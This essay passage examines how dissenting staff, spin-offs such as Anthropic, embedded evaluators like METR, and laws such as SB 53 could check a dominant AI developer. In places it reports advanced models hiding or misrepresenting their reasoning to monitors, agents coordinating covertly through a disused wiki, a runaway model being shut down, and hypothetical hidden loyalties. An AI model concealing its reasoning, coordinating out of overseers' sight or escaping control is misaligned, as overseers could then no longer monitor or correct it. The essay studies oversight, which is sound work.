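A simple calculation suggests that unshared evidence does the most damage when it carries as much weight as the view people started with. If two managers start with the same view of a plan and then learn about it separately, the typical gap between their estimates is proportional to √*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the weight of each manager's own evidence relative to their shared starting view. This expression is zero before either has learned anything, peaks at 0.5 when *r* is 1, and falls to 0.3 when *r* is 9, because by then both know enough to be nearly right. Spin-offs from carmakers and laser firms roughly follow this pattern, becoming more common as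 the parent firm ages and later less common.

Successful firms also tend to produce more and better spin-offs, presumably because their employees learn more. That is a problem for a dominant actor, which would be the best place to learn how to build advanced AI. About 18 percent of new carmakers between 1895 and 1969 were spin-offs. In *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) uses the disagreement theory to explain why the American car industry gathered around Detroit, where a few successful early firms produced many of the later ones.

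The best-known example of a leader losing his position this way comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1957 eight researchers at William Shockley's laboratory, unhappy with his management and his choice of product, asked his financial backer to replace him. The backer eventually sided with Shockley. The eight left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which soon overtook Shockley's company. Two of them later left Fairchild to found Intel.

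Dissenters sometimes leave to continue work that their employer is giving up. Thompson and Chen note in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spin-offs continued with technologies their parent companies were abandoning. An AI leader who ordered a long pause might lose the people who most wanted to keep training models, and investors would probably prefer their plans to those of colleagues who wanted to stop.

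### The companies that left OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has produced more prominent AI spin-offs than any other developer. The table compares three of them with a newer one from Meta.

| Company | Founder's departure | Stated reason or aim | Early funding | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 | More care with increasingly powerful models | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 | A public company with one of the strongest models in late 2026 |
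| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 | Safe superintelligence as the only product, free of commercial pressure | $1 billion in 2024, about $2 billion in 2025 | No product by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 | Time for her own exploration, then AI that people can adapt to their needs | $2 billion in 2025 | Sells tools for adapting models, but has lost several founders |
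| Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs | Yann LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 | A different technical approach from language models | About $1 billion in 2026 | Early research |

Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI about both safety and control. The two disagreements are hard to separate, because someone who doubts that a leader will be careful has a reason to want both different safeguards and a different leader. Amodei has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. Journalists have also described disputes over who ran OpenAI's research, and distrust of Altman.

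Sutskever tried to change OpenAI from within by voting to dismiss Altman, and left about six months after that failed. Murati did not cite a safety dispute as her reason for leaving. LeCun disagreed about strategy, since he thinks language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence, and he is skeptical of predictions that AI will cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to get control of the company, and founded a competitor, xAI, five years later.

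Money can also break up spin-offs. Safe Superintelligence lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025, and three founding members of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI in January 2026. An established developer with more money and computing power may recover some of the people it lost.

Anthropic is the only clear example of an AI spin-off catching up with its parent, OpenAI. Its founders included people who had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and it released its own model, Claude, to the public in March 2023. But Google already had comparable expertise and far more computing power, so OpenAI would have had a strong rival even without Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines raised billions of dollars on their founders' reputations, yet neither is among the three developers with the strongest public models as of December 2026. Most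 dissenters may therefore threaten a leader's position less than Anthropic's example suggests, though even one success would hurt a dominant actor.

### Departures that founded no rival

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. His departure had little effect on the project. Rotblat turned to medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

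Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected that companies under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. A better-run competitor would therefore not have solved the problem as he saw it.

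Some people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Samuel Marks, another researcher, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon, explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was going to METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. Anthropic lost his expertise but did not gain a competitor.

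David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit after three and a half years. In an essay published on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough," according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. If Robinson is right that the problem is cultural, a new approval rule would not fix it, because the same people would apply it just as hastily.

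These departures informed the public and may have embarrassed the companies, but they did little to reduce either company's lead. People who think nobody should yet be building more powerful AI have an obvious reason not to found another developer. The departures most likely to weaken a dominant actor may therefore be those of people who disagree with it about strategy or leadership.

### Whether to leave or stay

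In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits he once believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

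Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that does not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. If many researchers took his advice, the leading companies would lose some of their expertise and LawZero might become a significant developer.

Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Insiders may also be the only people who can stop a particular mistake. In the earlier example, five reviewers each flag 60 percent of dangerous training runs. If the two most worried resign and the leader replaces them with people who never flag anything, the share of dangerous runs that a majority vote catches falls from 68 to 22 percent. If one flag is enough to stop a run, the share falls only from 99 to 94 percent. Leaving does much more harm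 in a company where it takes several reviewers to stop a run.

Dissenters who stay also take a risk, because they may be heard without having any influence. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War could become tame dissenters, whose colleagues expected their objections but did not act on them. The officials felt they had done their duty, and their colleagues felt they had heard the other side. An AI researcher who loses every argument about safety but keeps improving the product may be in the same position. A researcher could guard against this by choosing in advance which decision would be a reason to quit.

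In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were still arguing inside the companies. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described models much more powerful than any the two companies had released. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

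Staff also disagreed about whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Keeping the best models internal would also give employees more to lose by leaving, because they couldn't buy access to those models as customers. The practice might protect the company's lead, but insiders would be almost the only people able to warn about those models.

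### What could hold dissenters

Giving dissenters a real hearing is the remedy that interferes least with warnings. If two teams disagree because each has evidence the other has not seen, showing both teams all of it may end the dispute. Sharing evidence will not satisfy people who want different things, and if hearings never change a decision, they will eventually stop persuading anyone to stay.

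OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows how confidentiality rules can conflict with open disagreement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from speaking freely. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared, and colleagues who are also unsure may say less to evaluators.

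High pay is a poor way to protect a lead, because someone who leaves to found a rival can expect investors to replace the lost shares with a stake in the new company. Someone who leaves only to give a warning gets nothing in return, so pay holds back whistleblowers more than founders. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. The incentive to stay quiet can grow as a company prepares to sell shares to the public. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

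A *non-compete agreement*, which bars a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for some time, targets the threat to the lead much more precisely. It need not stop anyone from talking to a regulator or a journalist. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce such agreements against ordinary employees. For a government project, a federal law could override California's rule. A non-compete would still weaken voice somewhat, because leaders have less reason to listen to engineers who cannot take their skills elsewhere.

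Classification, which makes it a crime to disclose certain information, would stop former staff from using secret methods in a new company. It could also stop them from explaining a danger to outsiders, and a leader who abused the project could classify the evidence. Of these remedies, it therefore does the most harm to internal checks, unless staff can take warnings that involve classified information to someone the leader does not control.

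Control over computing power may be the strongest barrier to a rival. Dissenters who remember every method still cannot train a frontier model without an enormous number of chips, and a coalition that included the chip suppliers could refuse to sell them any, even if they remained free to resign and speak out. A company that is merely ahead cannot cut off a rival's chips. An actor that can has removed a check on itself, because nobody could build an alternative however badly it behaved.

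### When a rival is a useful check

Anthropic has given people who distrust OpenAI another place to work and the public a second company to compare it with. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic said that following its own safeguards would make a pause unnecessary. Axios pointed out that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. If there had been only one project, it could have presented either position as the only responsible one.

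A developer's refusal can be less effective when it has rivals. Earlier in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and called Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the department's terms on safety grounds. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Having two developers made it possible for one to refuse, but it also gave the government another supplier.

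A bitter split can also make a race more dangerous than an ordinary new competitor would. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If the split cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, that safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Founders who leave because they think their old employer will cause a catastrophe have a particularly strong reason to want to beat it.

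Whether the benefits of a new rival outweigh this drawback depends on what the dominant actor is doing wrong. If its leader is slowly becoming careless or corrupt, a competitor with inside knowledge could expose the problem and offer staff and customers an alternative. But a new competitor would come too late to stop a leader who means to seize power within months. Anthropic took more than two years to release its first model to the public, even though it could buy the computers it needed.

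## Outside accountability in place of internal checks

A rival can expose a careless or corrupt AI leader, but a dominant actor has no close rival. Auditors, courts, legislators and foreign governments might expose such a leader instead. If they did this well, the actor might need few internal checks. Its leader could halt or restart any work without asking colleagues and then answer to outsiders for the results, much as Hamilton wanted a single president to answer to the public.

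### The four parts of accountability

*External accountability* is a duty to explain and justify conduct to outsiders who can impose consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability similarly in 2007. External accountability has four parts. Outsiders need *information* about what the actor has done, and the actor has a *duty to answer* their questions. Outsiders then pass *judgment* against some standard of acceptable conduct. Bad conduct has *consequences*, such as a fine or an order to stop.

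If one part of outside accountability is missing, the others can be useless. A journalist with a leaked safety report has information and can judge it, but cannot make the company answer questions. An auditor may get full answers and still change nothing if the company ignores the findings.

Information and sound judgment may be enough to correct an honest leader's errors, but blocking abuse also requires a way to compel answers and obedience.

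### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors.

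Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents, which had been coordinating through a disused German wiki. The public learned of this only because independent researchers found it.

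Evaluators who test only finished models can miss what happens earlier. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose during development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument seems right. It matters even more for a dominant actor, which might use its best models for years without releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company could use such models to automate its own research without outsiders seeing it.

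On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, although nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay for them. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six METR employees can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR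 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

In the role Amodei describes, these evaluators can report their findings but have no power to halt a training run or block a release. METR publishes its results, so any consequences depend on whether Anthropic's managers, its customers or a government act on them.

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR's reviews have already corrected some mistakes. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have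 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The private version of Anthropic's August report was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but readers could easily have imagined a figure much further below two.

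Anthropic has also kept more of the evidence from the public as METR's access has grown. In March METR (2026) counted five redactions and judged that publishing the redacted passages would not have told the public much more about the risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, so readers know that something is missing but must trust METR about what the missing evidence shows. A dominant actor would have less reason to fear competitors, but it could still cite the danger of theft, including theft from evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys and probed its systems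 this year, apparently without reaching anything sensitive.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's September promise of employee-level access. METR's first assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction on publishing keeps rumors out of the reports, but it would also help managers suppress what a worried employee had told an evaluator.

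Judgment may be the weakest part of all these arrangements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore see all the evidence and still disagree about whether to stop.

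### Other instruments in December 2026

Each of the other instruments supplies some parts of accountability better than the evaluators do.

| Instrument | Information | Duty to answer | Judgment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Broad internal access | Voluntary agreement | Evaluators' own methods | Publicity |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company shows its auditor | Voluntary promise | No common standard for audits | No legal penalty |
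| SB 53, a California law | Safety plans and incident reports | Legal duty to publish and report | The law and the company's own plan | Fines |
| Whistleblower protection | Whatever employees report | None | Whoever receives the report | Penalties for retaliation |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony | Legal duty | Existing law | Damages and orders to stop |
| Legislatures | Hearings and subpoenas | Legal duty to obey a subpoena | Political debate | New laws and budget cuts |

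President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

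The Accord also leaves open who may audit, what makes an auditor independent and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope, or review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict auditor qualifications, but the Accord does lack them.

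Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers models that a company never releases.

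SB 53 is much weaker on judgment and consequences. A company largely writes the plan it must follow, so one that promises little can comply easily. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about two days of what Anthropic expects to spend under the Accenture partnership. The 15-day reporting deadline is also long. OpenAI's second halt of 2026 lasted 11 days, so a developer could stop and restart its work before it had to tell the state why. Congress could also override the law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should primarily set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

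SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October over their communications with METR could not simply have relied on this provision. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

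Courts can force people to answer under oath, but they are slow. Musk's lawsuit revealed a lot about how OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, but the jury reached its verdict two and a half years after the dismissal. Courts can also make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside regulation. Liability is less effective at deterring a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

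Legislatures can summon executives and cut off public money, as Congress did with the supersonic airliner, but they too are slow. Amodei describes political institutions in general as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Government agencies can sometimes act sooner. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. Such a law could impose consequences, which the voluntary arrangements lack.

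### Bank examiners who saw problems and deferred

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional branch of the US central bank, worked full time on the largest banks. Unlike METR, which can only report, the Federal Reserve could also restrict a bank's acquisitions or order it to change its practices.

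In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that before the crisis regulators had identified many weaknesses in how large financial institutions managed risk, but had not forced changes. The institutions looked financially strong, and their managers had promised improvements.

Even the people in charge did not know about some dangers. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, later told investigators that he learned only in the fall of 2007 about roughly $40 billion of mortgage-related holdings that soon caused huge losses. Until then, an examiner who relied on Prince for information would not have heard about them. A 2005 review had found that the New York Fed's team at Citigroup was too small for the number of problems it had to follow. In late 2008 the government put $45 billion into the bank to keep it from failing.

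In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's new president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong. Beim's confidential report described staff who deferred to the banks, were afraid to speak up and weakened their findings to reach consensus. One employee recalled that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen *capture*, in which regulators come to share the outlook of those they regulate. Beim recommended hiring people who would ask difficult questions.

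Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in October 2011, seemed to be such a person. She examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. On one recording, the Fed's senior supervisor for Goldman calls one of the bank's deals "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal only cautiously, and some of them worried afterwards that they had been too tough.

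The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance, and Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge rejected her lawsuit without deciding who was right about the policy, because the statute protected people who reported violations of law and the guidance she had relied on was not law. Someone who reported a breach of the voluntary White House Accord might go unprotected for the same reason. The recordings show only one team, but they suggest that the deference Beim described continued for more than two years after his report.

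AI evaluators have an important advantage over bank examiners. METR can publish its conclusions, whereas bank examination findings are confidential, so outsiders could not see when the New York Fed gave way. Publicity has helped in banking too. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks against the same hypothetical recession and published the results, and ten of them had to raise about $75 billion in total. But bank examiners deferred even though they had accounting rules and legal powers that AI evaluators lack, so access to a company is not enough to make an evaluator stand up to it.

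### Why outsiders would struggle with a dominant actor

Outsiders usually learn of a problem late. METR's November review concerned models that Anthropic had in July, nearly four months earlier. On September 20, by contrast, OpenAI staff shut down a runaway model in less than three hours. Evaluators inside the company could notice an emergency sooner than outsiders, but without the power to stop it, they could only ask someone else to act.

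Outsiders also need insiders to tell them where to look. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hidden loyalty has left traces in one of 100 places, evaluators can examine ten of them, and there is a 10 percent chance that an employee tells them where to look. They find the traces 19 percent of the time. Examining 20 places raises this to 28 percent. If they still examine only ten, but employees are confident enough to give a tip half the time, it rises to 55 percent. Protecting people who talk to evaluators may therefore do more good than hiring more evaluators.

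Evaluators may also go easy on a company that pays them or might hire them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Accenture helps other businesses use AI, which gives it an interest in good relations with AI developers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire refused. Funding from other sources helps. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Rotating evaluators between companies could also keep them from growing too close to any one company, but they would lose knowledge each time they moved.

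All these problems get worse as an actor outgrows the state. Fines would hardly deter a project that earns more than the government collects in taxes, and the police could not enforce a court order against a project they cannot overpower. If the government runs the project, the officials who should judge it may work for its leader. The two roles are already close on the White House task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies have obvious uses for powerful AI. Congress and the courts would remain separate, but officials could withhold evidence from them by calling it secret.

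### Checks set up in advance and foreign inspectors

Supporters of outside accountability can reply that governments should establish it before anyone becomes dominant. A law could forbid very large training runs unless the developer has a recent report from an evaluator it neither chose nor paid. A levy on all developers could fund the evaluators. Companies that supply computing power could refuse projects that lack a valid report, so that enforcement would not depend only on the police.

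A veto over training would let an outside evaluator stop the work as well as report on it, and would not hinder a pause. But an evaluator who works on site and holds a veto is much like an internal check employed by someone else. The proposal would then preserve unified command over decisions to stop training, but not over decisions to proceed.

Foreign governments could send inspectors who do not depend on the actor's own state. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked South Africa's nuclear disarmament, the country's government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Iraq did not cooperate. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research center at Tuwaitha but saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, while part of a secret weapons program operated in other buildings at the site. Inspectors discovered the program's extent after Iraq had lost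 the war and had to grant them much wider access.

A government can also expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. Other countries would then know that something was wrong, but they would still need a way to respond. A threat to cut off supplies to chip factories would be strongest while a dominant AI actor was still buying new chips, and might stop working once the actor could make its own.

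### Errors outsiders can catch and abuse they cannot block

Outsiders can catch many honest errors without help from internal checks, as long as the leader lets them in and listens. They are best at catching errors that develop over weeks, such as weak evidence in a safety report or a test that no longer measures what it should. METR has found such problems at Anthropic, which had invited the review but was free to ignore the findings. Outsiders are much less suited to catching a model that escapes overnight. For that, the project needs its own staff and monitors, authorized to stop the run immediately.

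Outsiders alone cannot reliably block abuse. A government stronger than the project could, but it would have to learn of the plan in time, probably from an insider. If the project were stronger than any government, outsiders could only publicize the abuse, and a leader who no longer needed customers or staff could ignore the publicity. Blocking abuse would then depend on people inside the project who could refuse to copy the weights, unlock a model or restart a run.

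Evaluators could still make it harder for abuse to begin unnoticed. If a leader cancelled the badges of the six METR employees and sent them home, they could tell the public within hours. But the people still in the building would decide whether to keep the computers running.
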